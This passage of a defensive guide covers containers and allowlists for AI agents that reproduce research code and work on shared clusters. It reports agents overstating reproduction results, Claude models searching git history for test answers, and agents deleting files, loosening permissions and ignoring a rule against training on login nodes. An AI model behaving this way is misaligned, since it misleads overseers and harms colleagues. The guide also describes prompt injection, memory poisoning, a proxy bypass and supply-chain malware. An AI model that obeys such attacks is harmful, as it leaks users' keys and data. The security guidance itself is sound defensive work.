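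Successful attacks therefore cluster in certain tasks. A model may resist nearly every attack in most tasks but be fairly easy to redirect in a few. The average risk doesn't apply to someone who runs one kind of task 1,000 times. Their risk could be close to zero or far above 63%, and they generally won't know which. Similarly, a thousand copies of one injected sentence are closer to one attack than to a thousand.

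Anthropic has since stopped reporting the benchmark behind the 0.1% figure because its models had been at or near the top score for several releases. The replacement, which Gray Swan developed with British and American government institutes and several AI companies, has 1,130 attacks. When used against Opus 5, they succeeded 0.2% of the time on one attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts. Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 faced different attacks, so the higher single-attempt figure doesn't mean that Opus 5 is worse.

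Results also vary a lot with what the agent is doing. These are Anthropic's figures for three models without the extra safeguards in its products:

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's newer benchmark, success within 15 attempts | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.0% |
| Coding, share of attempts that succeeded | 7.03% | 0.45% | 0.56% |
| Operating a computer, share of attempts that succeeded | 7.14% | 0.82% | 0.54% |
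| Using a browser, share of attempts that succeeded | 31.5% | 29.7% | 3.70% |

Mythos 5 looks excellent in the coding test, but attackers succeeded in nearly a third of attempts when it used a browser. Anyone who chooses a container's settings based on a low attack success rate should check that the test resembled their own task. The adaptive tests also favour the attacker, who can practise on the test scenarios and try many times. A real outsider usually doesn't know how the agent is set up, and repeated attempts may attract attention.

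Extra safeguards bring the rates down further. Anthropic uses classifiers called probes to inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. A product setting called auto mode adds another classifier that can block dangerous actions. With auto mode on, none of the 1,290 browser attacks against Opus 5 succeeded. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* sets this result beside OpenAI's admission the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Both can be true, because zero successes in 1,290 attempts would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.2%, even if the attempts were independent. Attackers will also look for methods that the test didn't include.

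Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) reports that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test in the card. It also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions.

Test results for OpenAI's models are another reason not to rely on a single number. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that, in OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks in the chat itself but 3.77% of indirect ones. Two other versions, Terra and Luna, did slightly better on the indirect attacks, failing on 3.32% and 2.94%. Anthropic's results for the same three models on the Gray Swan benchmark rank them in the opposite order. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against Sol 20.0% of the time, Terra 30.4% and Luna 43.9%.

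Willison distrusts products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because in web security 95% is a failing grade. The best models now do much better than that on single attempts, so a successful injection is probably quite unlikely for a person who summarises a few papers a week. A service that reads thousands of documents from strangers, some of whom will keep trying, still needs the container's limits to hold when the model fails.

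### Two cases the model couldn't catch

Some attacks get past a resistant model because nothing about them looks wrong. In Anthropic's phishing exercise of February 2026, Claude Code sent out a user's cloud keys in 24 of 25 runs. The malicious prompt came in an email that looked like a colleague asking for help. The employee pasted it in, so the model received it as an instruction from its legitimate user. Anthropic's model defences depend heavily on what the user appears to want, and Anthropic thinks a human contractor with the same instructions would have done the same thing.

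The 25 runs repeated one prompt after one employee had fallen for the email, so they measure how readily the model complied, not how often employees would be fooled. The result still shows that training a model to ignore instructions in documents won't help when an attacker persuades the user to type the instructions.

Keeping the cloud keys out of the container would have stopped this theft. An allowlist that omitted the attacker's address would also have stopped it, because the upload would have failed even after the agent had read the keys. Using both is sensible because a user may have a good reason to relax one for a particular task.

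In the Cowork case, Claude uploaded a user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account despite a network limit. The virtual machine's isolation did not fail. The upload got through because the allowlist proxy, which Anthropic had written, checked where a request was going but not whose account it would use. An outside party reported the problem.

Anthropic's fix was a proxy inside the virtual machine that intercepts requests to Anthropic and accepts only those with the session token issued to that machine, so it rejects any request that carries an attacker's key. The proxy also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something from the web, since data could leak that way too. The check has to happen on the user's side because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's request.

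A credential proxy can close the same gap in an ordinary container, as long as it replaces or rejects any key already in the request. If it adds a key only when one is missing, an attacker can supply their own key and the upload still succeeds.

Other allowlist entries have the same problem. Allowing a code-hosting site lets an agent download a library, but it may also let the agent push private files to the attacker's repository, using a token from the malicious document. Wang and Zheng make this point about OpenAI's address, which an agent may need for its model but which can also lead to endpoints an attacker controls. Sandlock can restrict requests by method and path as well as by host, so a user could allow downloads from one folder and refuse uploads. For encrypted traffic, this requires a proxy that decrypts it. Even a download request can carry a little stolen data in its address,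 so a short allowlist is still better than a long one with detailed rules.

### Injected text that outlasts the session

An attack that fails in one session can succeed in a later one if the agent saves the injected text and acts on it then. Chhabra and colleagues call this memory poisoning. Anthropic expects the problem to grow as agents carry more information from one session to the next. It lists product memory, `CLAUDE.md` files, mounted workspaces and the saved state of scheduled agents as places where an injection can survive and load again each time the agent starts.

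In the PDF example, suppose the organiser lets the agent keep a notes file so that its summaries stay consistent. Paper 17 leads the agent to add a line saying that the organisers want a copy of every budget file sent to a certain address. The container has no budget files and no route to that address, so nothing happens, and the organiser deletes the container. A week later, the organiser starts an agent on the laptop to help with the conference finances and gives it the same notes file. That agent reads no hostile documents, but it loads the line from the notes, and it has access to the budget and the internet.

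Each session would pass Willison's test on its own, because one had the untrusted content and the other had the private data and outside communication. The notes file carried the untrusted content into the other session. When deciding whether an agent is exposed, a user therefore has to count everything it loads from earlier sessions as untrusted if any of those sessions read untrusted content.

Saved text is harder to spot than a malicious hook because it contains no command for a scanner to find and may look like a reasonable preference. It can also persist outside the agent's own files. After the phishing exercise, Anthropic staff shared the working prompt in Slack, then realised some internal agents read Slack. They added a distinctive marker to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked it up.

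Anthropic thinks that classifiers that check saved material at the start of a session will need to become more common. Like any classifier, these will miss some attacks, so it is safer not to save the text at all. An agent that reads strangers' documents can usually work without memory. If it needs standing instructions, the user can write them and mount them read-only. Its summaries still have to be saved. If another agent will read them later, the organiser should store them apart from trusted notes and give that agent no more access than an agent reading the original papers would get.

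## Does a container make it safe to run the code that comes with a paper?

An agent runs research code because that is its task, whereas a hostile PDF can run code only if the PDF software has a flaw or the model obeys an instruction in the text. The agent downloads a repository that few people have used, installs third-party packages, and starts programs that nobody in the lab has read.

The authors are probably honest, so harm is more likely to come from a hijacked package or GitHub account, an ordinary bug that overwrites files, or an unchecked substitute that the agent chooses when something won't install. The researcher could lose keys, other projects, unpublished data or computing time, or get a wrong result. A container without keys or private data protects the researcher's machine well against these problems, but it does very little to make the result correct. This protection depends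 on the kernel, the container software and any proxy on the host, but not on anything in the repository or its packages.

A repository that someone built as a trap is harder to defend against, since the attacker also writes the instructions that the researcher follows.

### Opening the project

Code can run before the agent starts work. A repository can include a `.claude/settings.json` file, which lets a team share hooks and other Claude Code settings. When a user opens a new folder, Claude Code asks whether they trust it. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws in which Claude Code acted on a project's files before the user had agreed to anything.

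The security company Check Point reported three flaws of this kind over roughly the same period, which Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026), in *Caught in the Hook*, describe:

- **Hooks.** As soon as the user clicked to trust the folder, the repository's hook ran without a further prompt. The dialog had said that files might run "with your permission", so the researchers expected Claude Code to ask again. Anthropic fixed this in August 2025.
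- **Tool servers.** A repository's settings could approve the repository's own tool servers. The command that started them ran before the user could read the trust dialog. Anthropic fixed this in September 2025.
- **The model's address.** A repository could change `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL`, the setting that tells Claude Code where to send its requests. Claude Code then sent the user's API key to the attacker's server while the dialog was still open. Anthropic fixed this in December 2025.

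The three flaws Anthropic describes probably overlap only in part with Check Point's three. Check Point's hook ran just after the click, but Anthropic describes one that ran before the dialog appeared. Sonar's *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI* also reports hooks running before the dialog.

Anthropic says it fixed its three flaws the same way, by making Claude Code wait until the user has accepted the prompt before it reads and runs project settings. Similar flaws have appeared since. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-33068* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, versions before 2.1.53 took their permission mode from the repository's settings before deciding whether to show the prompt. NVD's *CVE-2026-40068* (2026) describes another flaw in versions 2.1.63 to 2.1.83. A crafted file in the repository could point to a folder the user already trusted, and Claude Code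 would then skip the prompt and run the repository's hooks. The attacker had to know or guess that folder's path.

Updating Claude Code closes all of these, but someone reproducing a paper still can't judge whether to accept the trust prompt, because they haven't read the code yet. The security company Adversa AI reports in *TrustFall* that one click on the prompt lets a repository start programs in Claude Code, Cursor, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot. It is safer to assume that the project's settings will run and to put the whole agent in a container before opening the folder, because a sandbox that covers only shell commands leaves hooks running on the host.

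Donenfeld and Vanunu showed that an attacker with the stolen API key could read and change files that a whole team had stored with Anthropic. A credential proxy keeps the key from being stolen. The researcher can also delete `.claude` and `.mcp.json` from the copy before opening it, since a paper's results shouldn't depend on either.

### Installing packages

Installing a Python package can run code from that package. Many research repositories have a `setup.py` file, which the installer executes, and packages with compiled parts may run build scripts and a compiler on the researcher's machine. The installer also fetches each package's dependencies, so a short requirements list can bring in a hundred other packages.

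In March 2026, attackers published two infected versions of LiteLLM, a Python package for calling different companies' language models. PyPI, the main registry of Python packages, blocked them after 2 hours and 32 minutes. Its *Incident Report* (2026) counts more than 119,000 downloads in that time and estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations were fetching whatever version was newest.

Willison (2026) explains in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* that one of the two versions hid its code in a `.pth` file, which Python processes each time it starts, so installing the package was enough to make the code run, even if no program ever used the package. The code looked for SSH keys, cloud and Kubernetes credentials, API keys, cryptocurrency wallets and database passwords (*Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*) and sent them to the attacker's server. Datadog Security Labs'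 *Litellm And Telnyx Compromised On Pypi* (2026) advises treating every credential on an affected machine as stolen.

A paper's code can install LiteLLM through another package, even if the paper never mentions it. Willison (2026), in *LiteLLM Hack*, cites an analysis that found 2,337 packages depending on LiteLLM, 88% of which allowed the malicious release. The company FutureSearch discovered the attack because a tool server in the code editor Cursor had installed LiteLLM indirectly. According to *LiteLLM PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026), a bug made the malicious code start copies of itself until the machine ran out of memory, and without that bug it would have run silently. In a container with memory and process limits, only the session would have crashed.

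A container set up for the reproduction would have held none of the credentials the code was looking for. An allowlist that permitted only the package registry would also have blocked the upload. PyPI accepts new packages at a different address from the ones that serve downloads, so an allowlist can permit downloads alone.

A few weeks later, attackers compromised PyTorch Lightning, a package that many research projects use to organise model training. Sonatype's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published* reports that they hijacked a publisher's account and released two malicious versions on 30 April 2026. The added code collected developers' credentials and published infected versions of packages. On that day, a requirements file with the line `lightning>=2.0` could have installed the malware, but pinning an exact earlier version with `lightning==2.1.0`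 would have prevented this.

*PyTorch Lightning 2.6.2 / 2.6.3 Compromised on PyPI* (NewMaxx, 2026) reports that this code was in the package's `__init__.py` file, so it ran when a program imported Lightning. If the researcher allows some network access while installing packages but none while running the experiment, code like this first runs when it can't contact anyone. But agents often import a package during installation to check that it works, which would run the code while it has some network access.

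OSV's *PYSEC-2026-508* (2026) reproduces the maintainers' advice to replace every exposed credential and rebuild affected systems from a clean state. That is a lot of work on a laptop. In a session container that never held a credential, the researcher only has to delete the container and start again with another version.

### Substitutes chosen by the agent

Old research code often fails to install, and agents are good at working around this. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) had four agents each try to reproduce one result from each of 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference. Some packages had no ready-made version for the processors in the researchers' cluster. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the strongest of the four agents, rebuilt one such package from its source code. For another paper, it replaced the package with a port it had not validated, and the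 benchmark's grader disqualified the result.

That substitution damaged only the science, but an agent looking for a replacement can also find malware. Aalto Scientific Computing's *AI Agents on HPC*, guidance for users of a Finnish university's cluster, warns that agents may install packages whose names imitate popular ones. Techzine's *Fake GitHub projects lure AI agents into malware* reports on a campaign of about 7,600 malicious GitHub repositories, more than 1,400 of which posed as AI tools. The researchers who found the campaign say that both people and AI agents recommended or downloaded the repositories.

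Aalto suggests installing the packages before starting the agent. This works well if the paper's installation instructions are still valid. If they aren't, researchers often want the agent to fix the installation, so it is more realistic to let the agent install software inside a container. The researcher should still read the list of what the agent installed.

### Loading model files and running notebooks

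Model files can contain code, even though they look like data. Many PyTorch models come in Python's pickle format, which can hold instructions that run when a program loads the file. Recent versions of PyTorch block most of these instructions by default, but research code may use an older version or turn this protection off. The safetensors format avoids the problem because it holds only the numbers and their labels.

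A model's download page can also include ordinary programs. In May 2026, an account called Open-OSS published a copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model page on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) explains that the repository's `loader.py` downloaded a program that stole information from Windows computers. The site showed more than 200,000 downloads, but that count is a poor measure of how many people lost data, because infection required running `loader.py` or `start.bat`, and heise online's *Infostealer on AI platform Hugging Face disguised as OpenAI repository* reports that automated accounts had supplied most of the page's likes.

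An agent that follows the instructions on a model page would probably have run `loader.py`. The Windows program would have failed in a Linux container, but a Linux version would be easy to write. A container with an allowlist and no keys would have limited what either version could do.

Opening a Jupyter notebook doesn't run its Python code, but reproducing the results does. Notebook cells can also run shell commands, and authors often put `pip install` in the first cell. Each run can then install new packages, including versions released after the researcher checked the earlier ones. If the notebook runs without network access, that cell fails, and the researcher can see that it tried to download packages.

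### A paper's repository that attackers did compromise

In March 2026, attackers added malware to hundreds of Python repositories on GitHub, including machine-learning research code. One of those listed in *ForceMemo* (Sharma, 2026), an investigation by the security company StepSecurity, is `BierOne/ood_coverage`, which the attackers altered on 12 March. The investigation describes it as the code for a paper at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference.

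The attackers don't seem to have cared about the paper. They stole developers' GitHub tokens through malicious code-editor extensions, then altered the repositories in each account they took over. The last genuine change to another repository in the same account was dated April 2019. Old research code like this is a convenient target because people still download it long after its authors stop looking at it.

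The attackers added their code to the end of a file such as `main.py` or `setup.py`, where it ran when someone installed the repository or started the altered program. They replaced the latest commit (the most recent saved change) instead of adding a new one, and kept its message, author and original date. Only a second date, which records when someone last rewrote the commit, showed the change. `git log --format=fuller` shows both dates. A gap of several years between them in an abandoned project is suspicious, although honest authors sometimes rewrite old commits.

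StepSecurity ran one of the infected `setup.py` files, from a different project, and recorded its network traffic. After about 10 seconds, the file's code fetched instructions from the Solana blockchain, a public ledger that nobody can easily take down. It then contacted the attackers' server, downloaded the program Node.js into the home directory, and prepared to run an encrypted script with it. StepSecurity couldn't decrypt that script, but the rest of the attack resembles earlier ones that stole passwords, SSH keys and cryptocurrency wallets.

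An allowlist containing only the package registry would have stopped this attack at its first step, because the proxy would have refused all nine addresses the malware had for reaching Solana. With open egress, the script could have run in the container, but it would have found no browser, wallet or SSH key there. In either case, deleting the container would have removed the file that the malware leaves in the home directory to time its next check.

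This is a confirmed compromise of a paper's repository, but Sharma does not name any researcher or agent harmed by running the code. Damage from machine-learning software is better documented for widely used packages such as LiteLLM, which are installed on far more machines than any single paper's code.

### Why reproduction benchmarks use containers

Researchers who test agents on papers' code usually isolate each run, but mostly to make their measurements reliable. *DeltaML-Bench* (2026) gives agents 48 tasks based on research repositories and runs each task in its own Docker container with one graphics processor. Its stated reasons for using containers are to make runs reproducible and to keep one run from contaminating another. *Automated Table Reproduction via Code Generation* (2026) selects papers that already come with a Docker image, because Docker and similar technologies are now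 standard when reviewers evaluate the code behind papers. It also requires code that gives the same results each time, to compare agents reliably.

*DoGBench* (2026), a test of how well agents write documentation, reports contamination in an earlier version, where 31% of runs found the original answer online and 6% copied from the work of other agents on the same machine. The current version gives each run a fresh container with no network except a connection to the model. Someone protecting private files would choose nearly the same settings.

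Benchmarks often allow access that a security-minded user would block. *EvoMaster* (2026), an agent system for scientific work, ran PaperBench tasks, in which an agent writes code to implement a paper. The containers made the paper read-only and limited memory and processor use, but the agents could still retrieve web pages. That is reasonable for public papers and machines without secrets, but if a lab copies the set-up and adds its own data, the data could leak through that web access.

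Some agent systems require a container. AI-Researcher, one of the systems that *MLReplicate* (2026) tested, needs a Docker or Singularity sandbox for the part that runs code.

A container image also doesn't keep a paper reproducible forever. *EnvAgent* (2026) points out that people have to maintain these environments as their packages change. A saved image reduces that work because it already contains the packages, but anyone who rebuilds it from a package list that doesn't fix versions may get different software.

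### One reproduction from download to result

One of the results in *RECLAIM* comes from SharpZO, a method for adapting a model that handles both images and text. Salunkhe and colleagues set the target as an accuracy of 79.42% on EuroSAT, a public collection of satellite images. Suppose a researcher wants an agent to reproduce that number from the authors' code. The work divides into stages with different access:

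| Stage | Code that runs | Network | Files and keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch | None from the repository | GitHub and the sites that host the data and model | An empty folder |
| Install | Installers and build scripts | Package registry and model proxy | A copy of the code, with no dataset and no keys |
| Run | The experiment | None | Code and dataset read-only, with one writable results folder |
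| Inspect | The researcher's own script | None needed | The results folder |

**Fetch.** The researcher clones the repository from the link in the paper and records the commit's hash, a checksum that changes if anyone alters the commit. If the paper gives a hash, the researcher uses that version, which protects against a replaced commit like those in the March attack. The researcher also downloads the images and the pretrained model before running any project code, so the installation stage's allowlist can leave out GitHub and Hugging Face, which accept uploads as well as downloads.

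**Install.** The agent now starts in a fresh container and gets the packages working. PyPI recommends a dependency cooldown, which makes the installer ignore very recent releases so that others have time to spot malware. Three days would have been enough to avoid the infected LiteLLM versions. For an old paper, a fixed date is better still:

`python -m pip install --uploaded-prior-to=2025-12-01 -r requirements.txt`

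With this option, available from pip 26.0, the installer ignores anything uploaded after the chosen date. This excludes all the infected releases of 2026 described above. It also gives the researcher roughly the versions used for the paper, which makes them more likely to get the same number. However, old versions may not work on new hardware, as *RECLAIM*'s agents found, and the date does not apply to packages that the requirements file fetches directly from GitHub.

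The agent then records what it installed. A lock file, made with `uv lock` or `pip-compile --generate-hashes`, identifies the exact files. According to PyPI, a list from `pip freeze` isn't enough because it gives names and versions without checksums. The researcher saves the installed environment as an image.

The code then runs in a new container started from that image, with no network access. If the code tries to download a file, the download fails, and the researcher can decide whether to fetch the file by hand. The container has a time limit. It usually needs access to a graphics processor, which weakens the isolation somewhat.

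The agent needs a connection to its model, but the experiment does not. If the experiment runs inside the agent's container, it can use that connection to send requests at the researcher's expense. A cleaner setup has a small program on the host start the experiment in a separate container and return the log to the agent. That program should accept only requests to run this experiment, not arbitrary Docker commands.

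A researcher who wants to try the method on private images can mount them read-only at this stage, since the code can get data out only through the results folder. The agent shouldn't read those images or detailed output about them, because whatever it reads goes to the model provider.

The researcher should check that the results folder contains what they expected, such as a log, a table of predictions and perhaps a chart. Text files and ordinary images are fairly safe to open elsewhere. A notebook or a model in pickle format can run code on the laptop that opens it, so the researcher should leave those behind or have the experiment save the model as safetensors.

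The researcher then calculates the accuracy from the predictions with a short script, instead of copying the number from the log. Keeping the correct answers for the test images out of the container is even better, because then neither the code nor the agent can produce good predictions by reading them. Some experiments need small changes to run without those answers.

### What still gets through

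**False results.** *RECLAIM*'s four agents reported success in 128 of 400 attempts, while the grader found that 73 of the 400 had succeeded. MiniMax-M2.7 overstated its results the most, reporting 43 successes when the grader confirmed 10. DeepSeek-V4-Flash understated its results, reporting 19 when the grader confirmed 27. The grader was also a language model, but it agreed fairly well with human graders. The study left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of their cost, so the best current agents may do better.

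Many of the failures would look like success to someone who saw only the final number. In nine runs, the main failure was that the agent reported a figure from the authors' files instead of one from its own experiment. In 38, the agent measured the wrong model or file. Honest authors can cause such mistakes. For seven papers, the released settings differed from those in the paper. Agents also take shortcuts when nobody intends harm. Anthropic has seen Claude models search a project's git history for the answers to a coding test. A container doesn't prevent any of this, because none of it requires access to anything outside it.

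*RECLAIM*'s grader traced every number to the run that produced it and sometimes recalculated it from saved files. A researcher can do the same for the one or two numbers that matter. A different result doesn't prove the paper wrong, even if the agent was faithful to the experiment. In 76 runs, the agent ran a faithful version but missed the target, and the study couldn't separate the agent's errors from random variation or differences in hardware.

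Malicious code in the experiment can steal time on the graphics processor while the session lasts, for example to mine cryptocurrency. Mining normally requires a network connection, so a thief gains little from a run without one, though an ordinary bug can still waste the time.

A limit on processor time helps only if it is close to what the job needs. The *RECLAIM* papers with the largest allowance each had 96 hours on an H100 processor, and agents used 6.2% of that, or about 6 hours per paper. Other code could have used the remaining 90 hours, worth about $180 at the study's rate of $2 an hour, without going over the limit. It makes sense to start with a short limit and extend it when the log shows real progress.

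A container doesn't protect against code that someone later runs outside it. If the reproduction succeeds, the researcher may well copy the useful parts into the lab's project. Any malware in them, which had nothing to steal in the container, then runs on a laptop with the user's keys.

Reviewing the agent's changes doesn't catch malware that was already in the code. If an attacker altered `main.py` before the researcher downloaded it, a comparison with the downloaded version shows only the agent's few edits. The researcher has to read all of any file they plan to reuse, or copy only the functions they understand. Lock files need the same care, because a colleague who installs from one gets exactly the packages that the agent chose. If nobody has time to read the code, it is most practical to keep running it in a container.

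### A repository built as a trap

Attackers already publish fake research code to target security researchers, who often download and run short programs that demonstrate new software flaws. LinuxSecurity describes ChocoPoC, a Python backdoor that attackers hid in repositories offering such programs. Datadog Security Labs reports that an earlier campaign stole SSH private keys and Amazon cloud keys from security researchers and others who ran such code. The same method would work with a repository that claims to implement a popular paper that was released without code.

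Both campaigns would have found little in a container without keys. But an attacker can write in the setup instructions that the code needs a Hugging Face token or a login for an experiment-tracking service. Honest repositories often ask for these too, so neither the researcher nor the agent has much reason to be suspicious. If a run does need an account, the researcher can create a separate one that contains nothing else. The instructions can also include a prompt injection aimed at the agent.

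Malicious code that comes with a paper can produce plausible results in the container and do harm only when it detects a network connection or a real home directory. A clean run is therefore weak evidence that the code is safe to use elsewhere.

An attacker who expects a container may include a kernel exploit. The infected packages of 2026 targeted credentials on ordinary machines, and a default container without credentials would have protected against that. A microVM is a better choice for a repository that comes from an unknown account and isn't linked from the paper, if the researcher needs to run the code at all.

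## What can an agent damage on a machine that several people use?

So far, the files or keys at risk have usually belonged to the person who started the agent. On a lab server or university computing cluster, an agent can also harm colleagues who never chose to run it.

Suppose Ana, a PhD student, asks an agent to find out why her analysis crashed. She is allowed to run the agent, and it runs under her account. It may make a mistake, or a prompt injection in an error log or other text it reads may redirect it. Either way, it can do whatever her account can do. Her colleagues could lose data, computing time or the confidentiality of their work. Protecting them depends on the kernel, the administrators and the scheduler, which assigns a cluster's jobs to its machines.

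Li (2026), in *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior*, calls a redirected agent of this kind a "hijacked authorized agent". In Li's example, a user who belongs to two projects asks an agent to diagnose a failed job in one of them. A poisoned log leads the agent to read the other project's files or start an unrelated job. The system's records show only permitted actions by that user, because permissions describe what an account may do, not what its owner asked for. Li reports no measurements, so it isn't clear how often this happens.

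A container around Ana's agent does little to protect against a malicious colleague. Ben, who works in the same lab, can use his own account to delete the shared data without involving her agent. The container helps only if he attacks through her agent, for example by leaving instructions for it in a shared README file. It gives even less protection against an administrator, who can read the files and memory of any container on the machine.

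### How a lab shares files

Every Unix account has a user ID and belongs to one or more groups. Every file and directory has an owner and a group, and the system keeps separate permissions for the owner, for members of the group and for everyone else. The three basic permissions work differently on files and directories:

| Permission | On a file | On a directory |
|---|---|---|
| Read (`r`) | See the contents | List the names inside |
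| Write (`w`) | Change the contents | Create, rename and delete what is inside |
| Execute (`x`) | Run it as a program | Enter it and reach the files inside |

Suppose the lab keeps its data in `/data/proteins`. Members of the group `proteins` can read and write there, and nobody else can open the directory. Ben stores a month of measurements in it and marks the file read-only. Ana's agent can still delete that file, because deleting a file changes the directory, which the whole group can write to. The read-only mark only stops the agent from editing the file in place.

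The directory's owner can fix this with `chmod +t`, which sets the "sticky bit". After that, only a file's owner, the directory's owner or an administrator can delete a file in the directory. The setting doesn't extend to subdirectories, and it doesn't stop the agent from emptying a file that the group can write to. Some labs won't want it, because members can no longer delete the files of someone who has left.

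Reading is harder to control than deleting. Aalto Scientific Computing warns that agents usually inherit their user's file permissions. NERSC, an American national computing centre, recommends a mode that lets agents write only to a working directory, but points out that they can still read everything the user can. Ana's agent could therefore open Ben's unpublished results while looking for an example file and send them to the model provider without his consent, and he would probably never find out.

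### Deletions and exposed files on Harvard's cluster

*Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (Zheng, Marthen and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on what agents do to shared machines. The researchers collected logs from a Harvard cluster with 1,611 active users between 7 July and 1 August 2026. They examined commands on the login nodes, the shared machines where people log in to edit files and submit jobs, and counted a command as an agent's if a known agent program had started it. Agents issued a median of 3.53 commands a minute, compared with 0.17 for people.

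Agents ran `rm -f`, which deletes files without asking, about 101 times per user, compared with 18 times for people typing their own commands. Most of this was probably harmless tidying of temporary files. Agents' use of `rm -rf $VAR/`, which deletes the directory whose name is stored in `VAR`, is more worrying. In 3.5% of uses, the variable was empty, so the command became `rm -rf /`, which means delete everything on the machine. Standard Linux versions of `rm` refuse that exact command, but they allow `rm -rf $VAR/data`, which with an empty variable becomes `rm -rf /data` and would delete everything in the lab's shared storage that Ana's account can delete.

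Zheng and colleagues also saw that when something didn't work, agents ran `chmod 777`, which lets every account on the machine read, change and run a file. Only a file's owner or an administrator can change its permissions, so Ana's agent can't loosen those on Ben's files. It can loosen them on copies it has made of his files, or on a directory of Ana's that holds shared data. Outsiders still can't reach the files if a parent directory is closed to them, which is a good reason to set permissions on the lab's top directory rather than rely on those of single files.

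An agent can reveal a key without changing any permissions. On many systems, any user can see the full text of commands that others are running. If an agent puts a key in a `curl` command, those users can read it while the command runs, and it may remain in a log on the shared disk. Zheng and colleagues counted 127 exposed API keys in three weeks, but they don't separate those exposed by agents from those exposed by people. They also found a server that exposed the cluster to the public internet without a password.

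The study acknowledges an obvious weakness, which is that it compares agent users with different people who don't use agents. Agent users made up 19.5% of the population and submitted 55.8% of the jobs, but some of them may have been the cluster's heaviest users before they had agents. The deletions and exposed keys happened either way, but the study doesn't count how many files colleagues lost.

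### Overloading a machine without breaking any rule

On a lab server without a scheduler, everyone shares the processors and memory. If Ana's agent loads too large a dataset, Linux may kill a program to free memory, and that program could be the simulation Ben started last week.

A cluster reserves processors and memory for each job on its compute nodes, but not on its login nodes. The course *Recommendations on using the shell on shared HPC systems* says that the scheduler and disk quotas manage part of what users share, and that the rest depends almost entirely on users' good sense. A draft of the *AI agent guide* for LUMI, a European supercomputer in Finland, says that with 100 people on a login node, each can use roughly one processor core and 10 GB of memory, less than a recent laptop has. An agent that compiles a large program on every core it finds takes far more than its share, although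 LUMI limits what each user's processes can use.

Agents also add to the scheduler's load by repeatedly checking whether a job has finished. In the Harvard logs, they made 3.18 such queries per job and people made 1.87. Among the heaviest users, the gap was up to 14 times. LUMI says that tools that do this have made its scheduler stop responding, and it has temporarily blocked users until they could prove they had fixed their tools. Aalto's suggested rules for agents require at least 15 seconds between queries, but LUMI forbids intervals measured in seconds, so an agent that follows Aalto's rule on LUMI could get its user blocked.

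File searches cause a less familiar problem. *Using Agentic Coding Assistants*, from the American atmospheric research centre NSF NCAR, warns that one search through a large directory tree can slow a cluster's shared file system for everybody. The cluster keeps file names, sizes and permissions on separate metadata servers, and the search sends those servers a request for nearly every file. Agents search this way to learn how an unfamiliar project is organised. At Harvard, agents walked through directory trees about 7.9 times as often per user as people did.

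Even well-formed jobs can hurt the rest of the lab. Many clusters lower a group's priority as the group uses more computing time. If Ana's agent resubmits a failing job all night, Ben's jobs wait longer the next day, and the group may have used up hours it needed for a deadline.

### Instructions, rules and checks at USC

Telling an agent about these problems helps, but doesn't reliably prevent them. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), the researchers told their agent never to train models on login machines, but it did so once early in the project. They then added a script that rejected training commands outside a scheduled job.

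The University of Southern California has built a larger version of the same idea. USC CARC's *AI Coding Agents*, last updated on 16 July 2026, describes three layers that the university's computing centre has installed on the login and compute nodes of its two clusters. The layers apply to Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and users don't have to set anything up.

The first layer is a file of instructions that the model reads at the start of every session. It explains where each kind of storage is, how login nodes differ from compute nodes, and what to avoid. The centre calls this guidance rather than a hard stop.

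The second is a fixed list of permission rules. The rules forbid some actions, such as reading the user's private SSH keys, and require the user's approval for others. The administrator account owns the rule files, so users can't loosen the rules in the supported programs or turn off the approval prompts.

The third is a script, `precheck.sh`, that checks each shell command or file action before it runs. The script can block the action, ask the user or let it through, and it records the decision. It blocks heavy programs such as `mpirun` or a Jupyter server on a login node and tells the agent to submit a job instead. A plain `python script.py` needs one confirmation. The script also blocks destructive commands aimed at another group's project directory, even if Unix permissions allow them.

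That last rule would protect a neighbouring lab from Ana's agent. It is less clear whether it would protect Ben, who shares a group directory with her, because USC CARC describes the block only for other groups' data.

The centre first tested the script with an automated program, which sent it hundreds of made-up requests without running any of them and confirmed that it gave the intended answer to each. Then, during a maintenance period, staff put the agents through more than sixty real scenarios on the cluster and adjusted the rules according to the results. This is more testing than most universities describe. But the tests cover only cases that the staff thought of, and the staff tuned the rules on the same scenarios, so the results are little evidence of how the script would handle a command that nobody anticipated.

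USC's check also has the weakness that NVIDIA saw in approving `pytest`, since allowing `python script.py` doesn't limit what the script then does. Zheng and colleagues also consider command filters insufficient on their own. USC acknowledges that users can install their own copy of Codex, which USC's settings don't control. USC CARC says, "A hard, cluster-wide boundary also needs network and credential controls," and publishes instructions for setting those up.

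Purdue University's computing centre, RCAC, has abandoned the second layer. It used to publish permission settings for five agent programs, which it described as enforced on its clusters. Purdue RCAC's *Harness Settings (Retired)* says the centre withdrew them after review and testing because users install their own agents and a system-wide file "does not reliably control" these. The centre now provides only instruction files, and Purdue RCAC's *Shared Context* says users have to connect these to their agents themselves.

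USC's arrangement is still worth having because most users will run the supported program, and the most likely harm is an honest mistake that the script can detect. The arrangement would be a poor defence against an attacker who controls the agent and can hide a command inside another script.

### What other centres allow

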